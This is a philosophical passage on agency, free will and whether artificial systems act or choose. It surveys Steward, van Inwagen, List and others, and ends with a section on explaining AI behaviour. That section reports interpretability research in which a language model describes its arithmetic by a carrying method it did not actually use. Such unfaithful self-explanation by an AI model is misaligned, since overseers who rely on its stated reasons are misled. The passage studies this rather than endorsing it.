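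Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, is willing to call actions events, but argues that a theory about events can't be a theory of agency, because people often do something intentionally without making any movement. For example, a man who doesn't want to be disturbed lets the telephone ring. Similarly, a performer who wants revenge on the producer might spoil a show either by drugging the leading actor's drink or by staying at home. If she stays at home, no bodily movement of hers is the spoiling of the show, so there is no such movement for her desire to cause. Yet "she spoiled the show because she wanted revenge" explains what she did equally well in both cases.

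Hornsby concludes that we explain why a *person* did something, not why an event occurred. Davidson could answer that the performer's desire for revenge caused a decision to stay at home, which is an event. That may be true of the performer, but it is less convincing for someone who lets the telephone ring without thinking. Giddens had also counted refraining as agency and taken the person as the unit of analysis. Hornsby argues for this better than he did, and her argument doesn't depend on whether the performer could have acted otherwise.

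### Why now?

C. D. Broad objected in the 1930s that a person, unlike an event, doesn't happen at a particular time. Alice had existed for thirty years when she told her sister the truth at noon on Tuesday, so her existence can't explain why she did it at noon.

O'Connor can reply that although Alice does not occur at a particular time, as an event does, her opportunities and motives arise at particular times. For example, her sister asked about the money at a minute to twelve. On Clarke's account, datable events are among the causes. Neither philosopher can explain why Alice spoke at exactly noon rather than two seconds later, if both were possible. But nobody can explain why a radium atom decays at one moment rather than another either, and people who think one event can cause another without making it inevitable accept this.

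Helen Steward thinks that this kind of difficulty comes from a bad picture of agent causation. In Steward (2012), *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, she rejects the idea that the agent gives a push at the start of a chain of nerve impulses. She thinks that agents control their movements while they are making them. Alice waits until her sister sits down, then begins to speak, hesitates and starts again. If her control extends over the whole conversation, we can explain the timing of each remark by what had just happened. Broad's objection is much more damaging to Chisholm's 1964 theory, in which the agent causes the first event in his brain and other events cause what follows.

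### A thousand reruns

Peter van Inwagen had argued that determinism would leave people no choice about what they do, but he later worried that indeterminism seems to leave them none either. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he supposes that Alice tells the truth and that nothing beforehand made this inevitable. God then returns the world to exactly its state a minute before her decision and lets it run again, repeating this a thousand times.

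After ten reruns, Alice might have told the truth six times and lied four, but we couldn't conclude much from that. After a thousand, a stable proportion will emerge. Suppose she has told the truth in 700 and lied in 300. If her chance of telling the truth is 0.7 each time, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5. So if God repeated the whole series of a thousand, she would nearly always tell the truth between about 670 and 730 times.

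Until the moment of decision in rerun 1,001, Alice's character, reasons and efforts will be exactly what they were in the other reruns, whether those ended in a truth or a lie. Van Inwagen concludes that the outcome is a matter of chance, and he can't see how she has any choice about it. He thinks agent causality doesn't help. We can add that Alice caused the truth-telling in 700 reruns and the lie in 300, but which she will cause next looks just as much like chance as before.

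A believer in agent causality can answer that the figure of 0.7 summarises what Alice does and doesn't make her do it. Alice chooses in every rerun, whereas nothing chooses when a coin lands heads. The reruns show only that nothing before her decision settles it, which libertarians have always said. This seems a fair answer to the charge that she is not involved, but it doesn't explain why she tells the truth in rerun 4 and lies in rerun 5. Her wish to be honest explains the truth, and her wish to avoid a quarrel explains the lie, but nothing explains why she acted on a different wish each time. So O'Connor and Clarke can answer only half of Pleasants's objection, because they can explain why Alice told the truth but not why she did so *rather than* lying.

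If Alice had thought carefully and all her considerations favoured the truth, we would expect her to tell it in nearly all of the thousand reruns. Weber would call this decision freer than one that split 500 to 500, and it would be easier to explain. A compatibilist can call the decision free even if Alice tells the truth in all thousand reruns, but van Inwagen can do so only if she made herself so honest through earlier choices that were open.

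### Matching the physical odds

Derk Pereboom thinks that agent causality would give people the freedom that blame and praise require, but that we have good reason to doubt that anyone has it. Suppose the laws of physics give a certain kind of brain event a probability of 0.32 in certain conditions, and this event occurs whenever a person makes a certain kind of choice in those conditions. In 10,000 such cases, we would expect about 3,200 choices of this kind, give or take a hundred. If people are causes that the laws don't govern, they could just as well make 2,000 or 6,000. It would be a wild coincidence, Pereboom says, if free choices always matched the number that physics predicts.

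Clarke and O'Connor can deny that the match is a coincidence. A person's reasons depend on the state of the brain and determine how likely each choice is, so both sets of probabilities have a common source. Pereboom will then ask what freedom is left to an agent whose choices must conform to these probabilities. But a proportion over 10,000 choices doesn't determine any single choice, just as a country can have much the same number of weddings every year without anyone having to marry. The reply works, but it brings back the problem of Alice's twin, because a world with agent causes then looks exactly like one without them.

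A defender of agent causation can also accept that people's choices might depart from the odds given by physical laws. Martinez argues that Pereboom overstates the evidence from physics against agent causation. Physicists have confirmed their statistical laws very precisely, but on systems far simpler than a woman deciding whether to lie. Still, nobody has found such a departure in a human brain. Defenders who rely on one are making a prediction about neuroscience, and have so far given neuroscientists little idea where to look.

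### Steward's argument that action needs an open future

Most libertarians say that determinism would take away responsibility. Steward argues that it would take away action itself, a view she calls Agency Incompatibilism. This is the strongest current argument that agency implies a kind of freedom. It goes roughly as follows:

1. When an agent acts, the agent settles, at that time, what some part of his or her body will do.
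2. Nobody can settle at a certain time what the past and the laws of nature have already settled. So the agent must have a two-way power, to make that movement or not to make it.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settled every movement long ago.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody acts.

Steward supports the first two steps by describing how people ordinarily think. From infancy, she says, we treat some things around us as sources of their own motion, with a point of view and a body they control. We also think that no desire or decision, however firm, is enough to produce a movement, because the agent still has to act. This is why weakness of will makes sense to us, as when a man has every reason to get up, decides to do so, and stays in bed.

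She also criticizes the event-causal theory. Much of what people do, such as pacing aimlessly or jiggling a foot, has no obvious want and belief behind it. She also thinks the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. It defines actions as *bodily* movements with certain causes, but the only things that have bodies, rather than merely being made of parts, are those we already regard as agents.

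The two-way power that Steward requires is modest. She claims that every action is, under *some* description, something the agent was able not to do, even if that description mentions only the exact way in which a limb moved. She therefore allows that an agent may be unable to refrain from doing something. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but the cat can go round the bush by either side, creep a little faster or slower, and pounce sooner or later. A mother whose children are in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but she can still go in by the front door or the back.

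Frankfurt's Jones meets this condition, since Jones would not have been acting if Black had taken over. Fischer and Pereboom would again object that such alternatives are too slight to make anyone responsible, and it makes no moral difference which door the mother uses. Steward agrees, and argues that alternatives matter to responsibility only because only agents can be responsible and there are no agents without alternatives.

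A compatibilist will reject the second step. Even in a deterministic world, the light would have stayed off if the man in the hall had thought differently about his electricity bill. His thinking settled the matter, and earlier events settled it by causing him to think as he did. Steward would reply that the man then contributes nothing of his own. But the earlier events led to the light going on only through his thinking. Whether two things can settle the same matter at different times seems to me an open question about how we use the word "settle", and it is risky to make the existence of action depend on the answer.

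Another difficulty is that Steward's alternatives are so small. If physicists discovered that the cat's route, speed and timing were all inevitable one afternoon, though the cat watched the mouse and adjusted its steps as usual, most people would still say that it stalked the mouse. An undetermined difference of a centimetre in where a paw lands doesn't seem to be what makes the stalking something the cat does, especially if the cat doesn't notice it.

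Steward acknowledges that her conclusion seems to imply that physicists could discover that nobody has ever acted. She replies that physics can't settle the question alone, because determinism is a claim about all the facts, including facts about speeches and stock markets. Even if the laws of physics were deterministic in their own domain, determinism would follow only with the further, philosophical claim that physical facts fix all the others. In her view, the laws of physics allowed past stock market crashes without making them inevitable.

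Steward supports this with an argument about coincidence. In a story of Aristotle's, a man goes to a well for a drink and is killed by ruffians he meets there. We might be able to explain why he came and why they came, but their arriving together would still be an accident. When Steward types a paragraph, her fingers, eyes, balance and knowledge of English must all work together, and this can't be an accident. She thinks we have to explain it by the whole animal, which coordinates its parts. This is a good reason to mention the animal in the explanation, but not to think that its future is open, because an automatic pilot also coordinates many parts and could do so in a deterministic world.

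Steward admits that physicists might one day prove determinism, in which case she would withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This is sensible, but if her first two steps are truths about what acting is, she ought to conclude instead that nobody acts. Her willingness to give up the theory suggests that we are more certain that people and cats act than that acting requires an open future.

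Even if her argument succeeds, it doesn't show that agency implies the kind of free will that blame and praise require. She attributes two-way powers to many animals but moral responsibility only to human beings. She is undecided about whether responsibility needs anything like the power to create one's own purposes, but says she is closer to the compatibilists on this question.

### Experiments on ordinary belief

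Since Steward's case relies on how people ordinarily think of agents, psychological experiments can support or weaken it. In "The Folk Psychology of Free Will" (2004), the philosopher Shaun Nichols describes an experiment with young children. They watched a person open the lid of a box, reach in and touch the bottom. In a matching display, a ball rested on the lid and fell to the bottom when the lid slid away. Nichols asked whether the person or ball could have done something else or had to do what it did. The children generally said the person could have done something else and the ball had to fall.

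Nichols concluded from his results that ordinary people believe in agent causality. *Are the folk agent-causationists?*, a direct reply, argues that his data don't support this. A child who says that the person could have touched something else may mean only that the person would have done so if she had wanted to, which is Moore's everyday sense of "could". Steward also has reservations about how Nichols defined agent causality, but she takes the answers as evidence that we attribute two-way powers to agents and not to objects.

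In 2007 Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked adults to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the participants thought our universe is more like B, as Turri reports in *Exceptionalist Naturalism*, and a later study by Nichols, Knobe and colleagues found the same preference in several cultures. Turri points out that this doesn't show that people think human decisions have no causes. Participants may have chosen B simply because it was the only option in which something important is undetermined.

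Opinions about responsibility were much less stable. When Nichols and Knobe asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. But when they described a particular man in Universe A who murders his wife and three children to be with his secretary, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, takes this conflict between abstract and concrete cases as a sign that different psychological mechanisms produce the judgments.

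Turri's own seven experiments tested whether people think that agents can avoid what is inevitable, and whether they also think that actions have causes. In one, 240 American adults read about a person, a raccoon or a tennis ball that was on a narrow window ledge and was causally determined to fall. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether it could still avoid falling. The median rating was 5 for the person and the raccoon and 2 for the ball, although all three groups tended to agree that the fall was determined.

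In a larger experiment, 720 participants read that physics guaranteed that a person, animal, plant or robot was about to turn towards a light on its left. They rated whether it could still turn right. The average rating was 4.89 for a person, 4.72 for a dolphin, 4.43 for a crow, 4.27 for a cat, 3.89 for a grasshopper and 3.10 for a plant, and a robot scored lower still. This fits Steward's claim that we think of many animals much as we think of ourselves.

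Turri also found that people regard actions as having ordinary causes. He told 81 participants that everything in the history of the physical world was leading inevitably to a man's placing a certain bet, or making a certain donation, and that the man then did it. They rated possible causes from 1 to 7. For the bet, the man's wants scored 6.38, his beliefs 6.15 and activity in his brain 5.75, while the position of the stars at his birth scored 2.12. His upbringing scored 3.50 for the bet but 5.22 for the donation. In a later experiment, another group gave similarly high ratings to the man's wants and brain activity, and mostly agreed that he could have bet on another horse.

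To check that people weren't using "caused" loosely, Turri asked 101 participants about a bet that followed a news report of a horse's injury. They had to say either that the report caused the bet or that it explained the bet. Of those who read about a human gambler, 78 per cent chose "caused".

If these answers reflect a theory, it is closer to Clarke's or Kane's than to Richard Taylor's, because people accept both that reasons and brain events cause an action and that the agent could have done something else. But many participants seem not to have accepted that the outcome was inevitable. Turri's first experiment told 160 people that everything was leading inevitably to one bet or donation, yet on average they put its probability at only 86 per cent. The 26 who read about a human agent and put the probability at 100 per cent tended to disagree that he could still do otherwise, with a median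 rating of 2. In the second experiment, the corresponding group's median was 4, the midpoint of the scale. So it isn't clear that people who fully accept that an act is inevitable still think the agent can avoid it.

Experiments like these can show that philosophers who claim to speak for common sense are wrong about it, but they can't show that anyone has a two-way power. Steward suggests that our way of thinking about animals probably evolved because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals do work differently from inanimate things. Turri mentions research showing that people's intuitive theory of how objects move is deeply flawed, although it too is presumably useful enough for catching a ball. There may also be no single ordinary view for Steward to defend, since Nichols found in *Folk intuitions on free will* that people treat agency as indeterminist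 in some contexts and as determinist in others.

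## Whether artificial systems act and could act otherwise: the debate from 1999

In one of Turri's experiments, participants thought a robot about to turn left was less able to turn right than a plant was. The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that robots can have free will and that useful robots will need it. As a compatibilist, he could accept that machines obey the laws of physics, but he had to say which processes inside a deterministic machine amount to making a choice.

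### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy (2000) credits the sentence "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. He thinks a fairly simple computer can represent the same thought and act on it. He first has to explain what "can" means for a machine that will do only one thing.

He treats the world as a set of small machines that send each other signals. To find out what one of them can do, we imagine cutting its output wires and sending our own signals to the other machines instead. If some sequence of signals would produce a certain result, the machine can produce that result, whatever it will actually do.

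In his example, three machines start in state 0. Machine 1 sends the number 2 to machine 2, which adds whatever it receives to its own state. Machine 2 goes from 0 to 2, and since its state never goes down, it will never be in state 1. If machine 1 had sent a 1 instead, machine 2 would have gone to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because anything it sends only adds to the 2 from machine 1.

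This is close to Moore's conditional analysis, and Lehrer's woman with the red sweets is a problem for it too. McCarthy noticed that what an agent can do depends on where we cut between the agent and everything else. If we cut at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over. If we cut at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If we cut further in, where his decisions reach the rest of his brain, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

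McCarthy thought each of these senses of "can" is useful and none is best. If we kept narrowing the sense, we would end up saying that people can do only what they actually do, and the word would be superfluous. Lehrer's woman can take a red sweet if we cut between her aversion and her arm, but not if we cut on the far side of the aversion. This explains well why people disagree about her, but not which cut matters when we blame someone, a question McCarthy left aside.

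In a later paper, McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described the process of choosing. It has two stages. The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then does the one whose result it prefers. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in a situation s:

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂.

"Greedy John" chooses between an action that would leave him with $2.0 million and one that would leave him with $1.0 million. He prefers more money, so he takes the first. Everything here is determined, but John must represent an action that he will not perform to reach his decision.

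By this test, chess programs have a little free will, but McCarthy believed that almost no animals have any. A frog doesn't compare catching a fly with letting it go before it flicks out its tongue. Much human action also fails the test, because practice replaces comparison with automatic reaction. McCarthy proposed an experiment for apes in which an ape uses a lever to push a prize left or right, and six adjustable baffles deflect it to that ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could manage the other 32 without trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape foresees where the prize will go.

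McCarthy's criterion concerns how a system works inside as well as how it behaves. One program for noughts and crosses might compare the possible moves, while another makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table. Only the first has free will in his sense. This gives him an answer to Loyal and Barnes, who argued that no observation can show whether someone could have acted otherwise. An engineer can inspect the two programs and see which of them considers alternatives.

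But this is a modest freedom, because it doesn't require that John could have preferred less money. McCarthy was content with that. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

### Door closers and cash machines

Sociologists asked what part machines play in social life. The French sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that changes what happens as an actor, whether or not it could have done otherwise. Speed bumps make drivers slow down, heavy key fobs get hotel guests to hand in their keys, and automatic door closers set the pace for people walking through.

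In 2002 two German sociologists, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), objected that this bar is too low to distinguish a door closer from an interactive program. They also opposed the sociological tradition that reserves action for conscious human beings, because it answers the question by definition before anyone has looked at a machine. A year later, Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion*, criticised scholars who tirelessly repeat that only humans are free to act otherwise. The two men proposed three levels of agency:

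1. **Making a difference:** The behaviour changes something.
2. **Being able to act otherwise:** The system can also respond to new circumstances, or vary what it does.
3. **Acting with intention:** People also use words such as "wants" and "believes" to interpret the behaviour, or the system uses such concepts to control it.

A bank clerk and a cash machine can both count out money, and for most customers it makes no difference which one does it. But if a customer changes her mind and asks for a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can oblige her, while the machine carries on with its program. Only the clerk reaches the second level in this situation. For the third level, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mention programs that software engineers design in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. These concepts are part of how the software works as well as a convenient way for an onlooker to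 describe it.

All three levels come from Giddens. The third is based on his remark that people can usually explain what they do if asked. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer acknowledge in a footnote that they are using Giddens against his intention, since he meant the levels as aspects of a single concept. They think separating the levels avoids his difficulties over whether action has to be intentional.

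However, "could have acted otherwise" means something different in each example. Giddens's office worker could have walked out without any change in his circumstances. The clerk acts differently because the customer has asked for something different, and a deterministic system can be responsive in this way. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also count being hard to predict as part of the second level, but this is separate from responsiveness, since a fruit machine is hard to predict and responds to nothing, while a good clerk is responsive and predictable.

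They allow for degrees within each level. They put programs that choose between fixed options by if–then rules at the bottom of the second level, and systems that generate their own options at the top. The cash machine then seems to belong on the second level after all, because it withholds cash when an account is empty. They could reply that the appropriate level depends on the situation, and that the customer with the unusual request needs more than an if–then rule. Choosing the level by situation is a sensible way to study a bank, but it doesn't tell us whether the machine acts.

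On the third level, Isenböck argues that the intentionality people ascribe to things depends on their own intentionality and in a way derives from it. A program would then have beliefs only because its designers or users treat it as having them. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out that we also interpret other people without direct access to their minds. That is true, but somebody has to do the interpreting, so not everyone's intentions can come from an interpreter.

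### Four physical states and one decision

McCarthy and the two sociologists say little about whether a deterministic machine's future can be open in any sense. The philosopher Christian List thinks it can. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must act on beliefs and desires or something like them, it must sometimes have alternative possibilities, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to its actions. Determinism threatens the second condition, but List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

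In a simple example, a delivery robot stands in front of two doors that both lead to the kitchen. It aims to take a parcel there, its map shows that either door will do, and it has not yet picked one. At the level of aims and beliefs, this is a single state, U. The robot's circuits can realise U in four ways, a, b, c and d, which differ only in the last digits of an internal clock. Its program is deterministic.

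| Physical state now | Agent-level state now | Next physical state | Door taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | U | a′ | left |
| b | U | b′ | left |
| c | U | c′ | left |
| d | U | d′ | right |

Each physical state has only one possible successor. But in U the robot can take either door, because at least one of the physical states that realise U leads to each door. If the robot is in state c, then "it could have taken the right-hand door" is false given its physical state but true given its agent-level state. List holds that the agent-level state is what counts for free will, since we describe choices at the level of agents, not circuits.

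An incompatibilist will reply that the robot really was in state c, and that U leaves this out. We can create possibilities for a die in the same way, since "someone threw the die" leaves six results open. List can accept this because a die has no aims and controls nothing. The consequence argument is harder for him to answer, since the robot has no choice about the physical past or the laws that send it left. He has to say that we shouldn't hold the physical details fixed when we ask what an agent can do. This will seem like a change of subject to anyone who thinks an ability is worthless unless the agent could exercise it given *everything* that has already happened.

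The model also reveals a difficulty in List's account. Suppose the left-hand door is nearer and the robot always takes the shortest route. If we include this preference in the agent-level state, all four physical states lead to the left-hand door, and choosing the right-hand door is no longer possible even at that level. Yet List holds that an agent with a settled preference still has alternatives. In his own example, someone who dislikes alcohol predictably orders a soft drink every time but still has the capacity to choose otherwise.

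He relies on a different argument to get this result. When we explain behaviour as a choice, we assume that the agent faced several options, evaluated them and took one. Economists assume this about shoppers, and political scientists about voters. In this sense the right-hand door is an option because the robot evaluated it, which is nearly McCarthy's view and doesn't depend on the four physical states. The argument also establishes less, since Lehrer's woman considers the sweets but still can't take one.

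### Explanations that leave out the agent

List wants to avoid ascribing free will to every device. We can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation works just as well. He therefore ascribes free will only to systems whose behavior we can't explain without treating them as agents. He thinks this excludes chess computers too, because we can describe the program as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice.

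McCarthy counted chess programs among the systems that have free will, and here he seems to have the better case. A rule that takes each position to the next could be a table, and the programmer Ken Thompson built such tables for endings with five or fewer pieces. By McCarthy's test, a program that only uses such a table has no free will. But nobody can write out the table for the whole of chess, so we have to specify the rule by saying that the program picks the move with the highest value. List concedes in a footnote that if we do this, we may not have eliminated choice after all.

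It is also unclear who has to find the agent indispensable. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could calculate a program's next move from the state of its electronics. If such Martians could do the same with human brains, they wouldn't need to think of people as agents either. If free will depends instead on what human engineers can work out, a system might lose it when those engineers get better at understanding its circuits.

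List's condition about control suggests a better test. An intention makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. The exact state of his neurons doesn't make the difference, because he would still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently. By this test, the agent-level explanation is better even for someone who knows all about the neurons.

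By this test, the parcel makes the difference to whether the robot with no preference between the doors goes to the kitchen, because without the parcel the robot stays where it is. But the clock makes the difference to which door it takes. The robot therefore controls whether it goes to the kitchen, which its agent-level state settles, but not which door it takes, which that state leaves open.

Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs or aims, since the models produce whatever text is likely to fit and may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. List agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that this is largely an empirical matter. A model that learns to predict text might develop an accurate internal map of the world because the map improves its predictions. List also attributes free will to well-organised companies, whereas Giddens had denied that companies are agents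 at all.

### A player of Minecraft

List described what a system would need to have free will, and the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela claims that some systems already meet those conditions. His *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. These agents set themselves goals, break them into steps and revise their tactics when something goes wrong. Martela says they have "functional free will", a concept he builds from List's conditions and Dennett's view that we treat something as having intentions when this helps us predict it.

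He examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and fictional killer drones, which ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* describes as having the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the study found that generative AI meets all three conditions.

The drones can show what the conditions imply, but not that any existing machine meets them. Voyager is better evidence that one does. Suppose it has set itself the task of making a pickaxe and has run out of wood. Someone who knows its task and its surroundings can predict that it will look for trees, while someone who knows only the billions of numbers in its language model would struggle to predict anything. If that is enough for intentional agency, there is a good case that Voyager is an intentional agent.

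Martela goes further, telling The Debrief that we need to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. But to predict Voyager, we need to know its aims and which actions it will compare. We don't need to assume that it could have ignored the trees in exactly the same situation. His argument supports free will in McCarthy's sense and in List's weaker sense, but not in the libertarian sense. The Debrief adds that he considers the approach broadly applicable to popular language models, although he looked at only two systems. A chatbot that answers a single question may have no lasting goals or plan to revise, so the argument about Voyager doesn't automatically extend to it.

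### Consciousness, life and borrowed aims

One reason to deny that such systems have free will is that they may not be conscious. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall describe the connection between consciousness and free will as essential, though often implicit. The connection is plausible because if nothing feels good or bad to Voyager, it has nothing at stake in finding the wood. A functionalist can answer that we can tell what Voyager is trying to do, and what would make it change course, without knowing whether it feels anything. This answer seems right about choosing but less convincing about blame, since there would be no point in resenting a machine that could neither intend harm nor regret it.

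In a 2017 article quoted by List, Farnsworth sees present-day robots' "lack of being a Kantian whole" as the main obstacle to their having free will. Kant thought that the parts of an organism exist for the sake of one another and produce one another. A cat's heart and lungs keep each other alive, whereas a robot's battery does nothing to maintain its wheels. This gives an organism a stake of its own in what it does. A bacterium dies if it stops taking in food, but a robot can stop delivering parcels without harming itself. However, a bacterium can't weigh up options, so being alive is not enough for free will. To show that it is necessary, one would have to explain why a system that weighs up options on someone else's behalf isn't really choosing.

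Nyholm's 2018 objection is about where a machine's aims come from. He argued that machines don't act independently of people, and that we should think of humans and robots as collaborators, with the humans starting and supervising the work. List replies that a system that needs a prompt to become active can still exercise free will once it is active, just as a hibernating animal is still an agent in summer. List also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and deals with threats nobody has defined in advance.

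Voyager picks its own tasks, but its designers gave it the general aim of exploring. But people don't choose their first aims either, and Galen Strawson uses this fact to argue that they don't have free will. Anyone who applies this argument only to machines has to explain how receiving instructions differs from having an upbringing. A plausible difference is that people can come to reject what their parents taught them. If so, we should ask whether a machine can revise its most general aims for reasons, rather than whether somebody else supplied them.

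Steward's requirement of a two-way power is the most demanding. A deterministic program can't settle anything that its earlier states and inputs haven't already settled, so on her view it doesn't act. McCarthy and List would reject the requirement. Someone who accepts it might be tempted to add randomness to the program.

### Two scores and a random number

Language models already use randomness. The model gives each possible continuation of a text a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one continuation at random. A setting called the temperature determines how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose, to keep things simple, that such a model controls the delivery robot and scores whole actions, giving the left-hand door 2.0 because it is nearer and the right-hand door 1.0. At temperature T, the probability of going left is

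P(left) = e^(2.0/T) / (e^(2.0/T) + e^(1.0/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T)).

The probability that the robot goes left is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software takes the option with the highest score and the robot always goes left. At the other temperatures, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the robot left if the number is below the probability. If the number is 0.80, the robot goes right at temperature 1 but left at temperature 0.5, although the scores are the same.

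Suppose the robot has gone left. On Moore's analysis, it could have gone right at any temperature, because it would have done so if the scores had been sufficiently different. McCarthy would also say it could have gone right, because some other signal to its wheels would have sent it through that door. At temperature 0, it can go right but won't. For McCarthy, the robot has free will at any temperature if it got the scores by comparing where the two doors lead, but not if it merely reacted to the sight of a door. He agreed with those who say that randomness makes no difference to free will.

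Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer think we should look at what happens when circumstances change. If someone blocks the left-hand door and its score drops to 0.2, the robot now always goes right at temperature 0, so it can respond to the change. At temperature 1 it still heads for the blocked door 31 per cent of the time. Randomness makes the robot harder to predict and worse at adapting, although Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put unpredictability and adaptability on the same level.

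List's two senses of possibility lead to different answers. In one sense, the right-hand door is an option at every temperature because the robot evaluated it. In the other, an option is possible if the robot's agent-level state leaves it open. If that state includes the scores, the robot has an alternative at temperatures 1 and 0.5 but not at temperature 0. The random numbers play the same role as the clock digits in the earlier model. They also weaken the robot's control, because at temperature 1 it goes through the door with the lower score 27 per cent of the time, and on those occasions the draw rather than the robot's aims makes the difference.

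A libertarian will point out that computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value. With the same starting value, the robot would take the same door every time. Engineers could replace the rule with a radioactive source, which would make the future open if radioactive decay is undetermined. But then an atom would settle which door the robot takes, and Steward requires the agent to settle it. Van Inwagen's replay argument also applies here. In a thousand reruns with the same scores each time, the robot would go left about 731 times, and nothing about the robot would explain why it went right in the others.

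So randomness alone doesn't help on any of these accounts. Compatibilists don't need it, and libertarians need an agent who determines which possible outcome occurs. Weber would have expected this. Lowering the temperature makes the robot's conduct easier to explain by ends and means, since at temperature 0 "the left-hand door is nearer" explains every trip. At temperature 1, the same reason explains why the robot usually goes left, but only the random draw explains why it went right this morning.

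Weber would not call the robot free on that ground alone, because he defined a free decision by the agent's own considerations, and the scores might not reflect any. In a language model, one word can score higher than another merely because it is more common in the training text. Asking the model would not settle the matter, since the reason in its answer may not be the one that produced the score.

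### When people ascribe free will to machines

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall studied what people think about robots, in a chapter of a volume edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. They imagine robots that look, talk and act just like human beings but have sophisticated computers instead of brains. According to Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), a blog post on the research, people are more inclined to ascribe free will to robots if they have read that the robots are conscious, and they give most weight to subjective experience, especially emotions.

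This doesn't match any of the accounts that favour free will in machines. McCarthy required a comparison of consequences, and List's three conditions don't mention feelings. People may be thinking of responsibility when they answer. It is odd to blame a robot that can't feel guilt or suffer a punishment, whether or not it had a choice. To separate judgments about choice from judgments about responsibility, researchers could describe an unfeeling robot that does nothing wrong and ask participants whether it *chose* the left-hand door, without mentioning free will.

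Other evidence also suggests that people are reluctant to credit machines with freedom. List takes a 2024 study by Astobiza to suggest that the public generally does not believe machines have minds or free will. The robot's low rating in Turri's experiment supports the same conclusion.

These attitudes may be changing. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) observes that users increasingly attribute mental states to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely. He is writing about minds in general, not free will. But if Nahmias and colleagues are right about the importance of emotion, a chatbot that talks about its feelings should seem freer to people than a chess program that compares millions of moves, even if the chatbot doesn't compare any options.

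## Explaining what an AI system did: mechanisms, goals and stated reasons

Whether or not the delivery robot has free will, its owner may want to know why it went through the left-hand door this morning. An engineer might answer that the left-hand door had the higher score and that the random number came out below 0.73. A cook might say that the robot was trying to reach the kitchen by the shortest route. If a language model controls the robot, the owner could also ask the robot, which might reply that the left-hand door was nearer.

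These answers can all be true at once, but they need different evidence. The engineer needs access to the software. Her answer predicts what the robot would have done with other scores or another random number, and the same kind of answer can explain a malfunction. The cook only needs to have watched the robot for long enough. His answer predicts that the robot will change doors if someone makes the left-hand route longer, but not what it will do if a wire comes loose. The robot's reply is very easy to get, and it implies the same prediction about the longer route as the cook's answer, provided that nearness really did raise the score.

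### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Engineers can easily read off two scores, but a language model's scores result from billions of calculations that nobody designed individually. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace some of these calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

A single unit in a neural network usually has several unrelated functions, so the researchers built a substitute network that roughly reproduces the model's activity with 30 million "features". Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features fed into which, then suppressed or replaced some of them in the original model to see whether the output changed as expected from the trace. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital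 of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. This resembles Weber's reasoning about Marathon, except that the researchers could produce the kind of changed situation that Weber had to imagine.

They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum as near 92. Another computed that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for this conversation showed the same features active as before.

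Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Its reply describes well how schoolchildren add and leads to the right number, but it is wrong about what would happen if someone interfered with the calculation. The feature for "6 plus 9" also helps the model predict the year in certain journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which no one would expect from a description of carrying a 1.

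Explanations of this kind are still hard to get. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The substitute network is also an imperfect copy of the original model.

### A mouse, some ice and a thermostat

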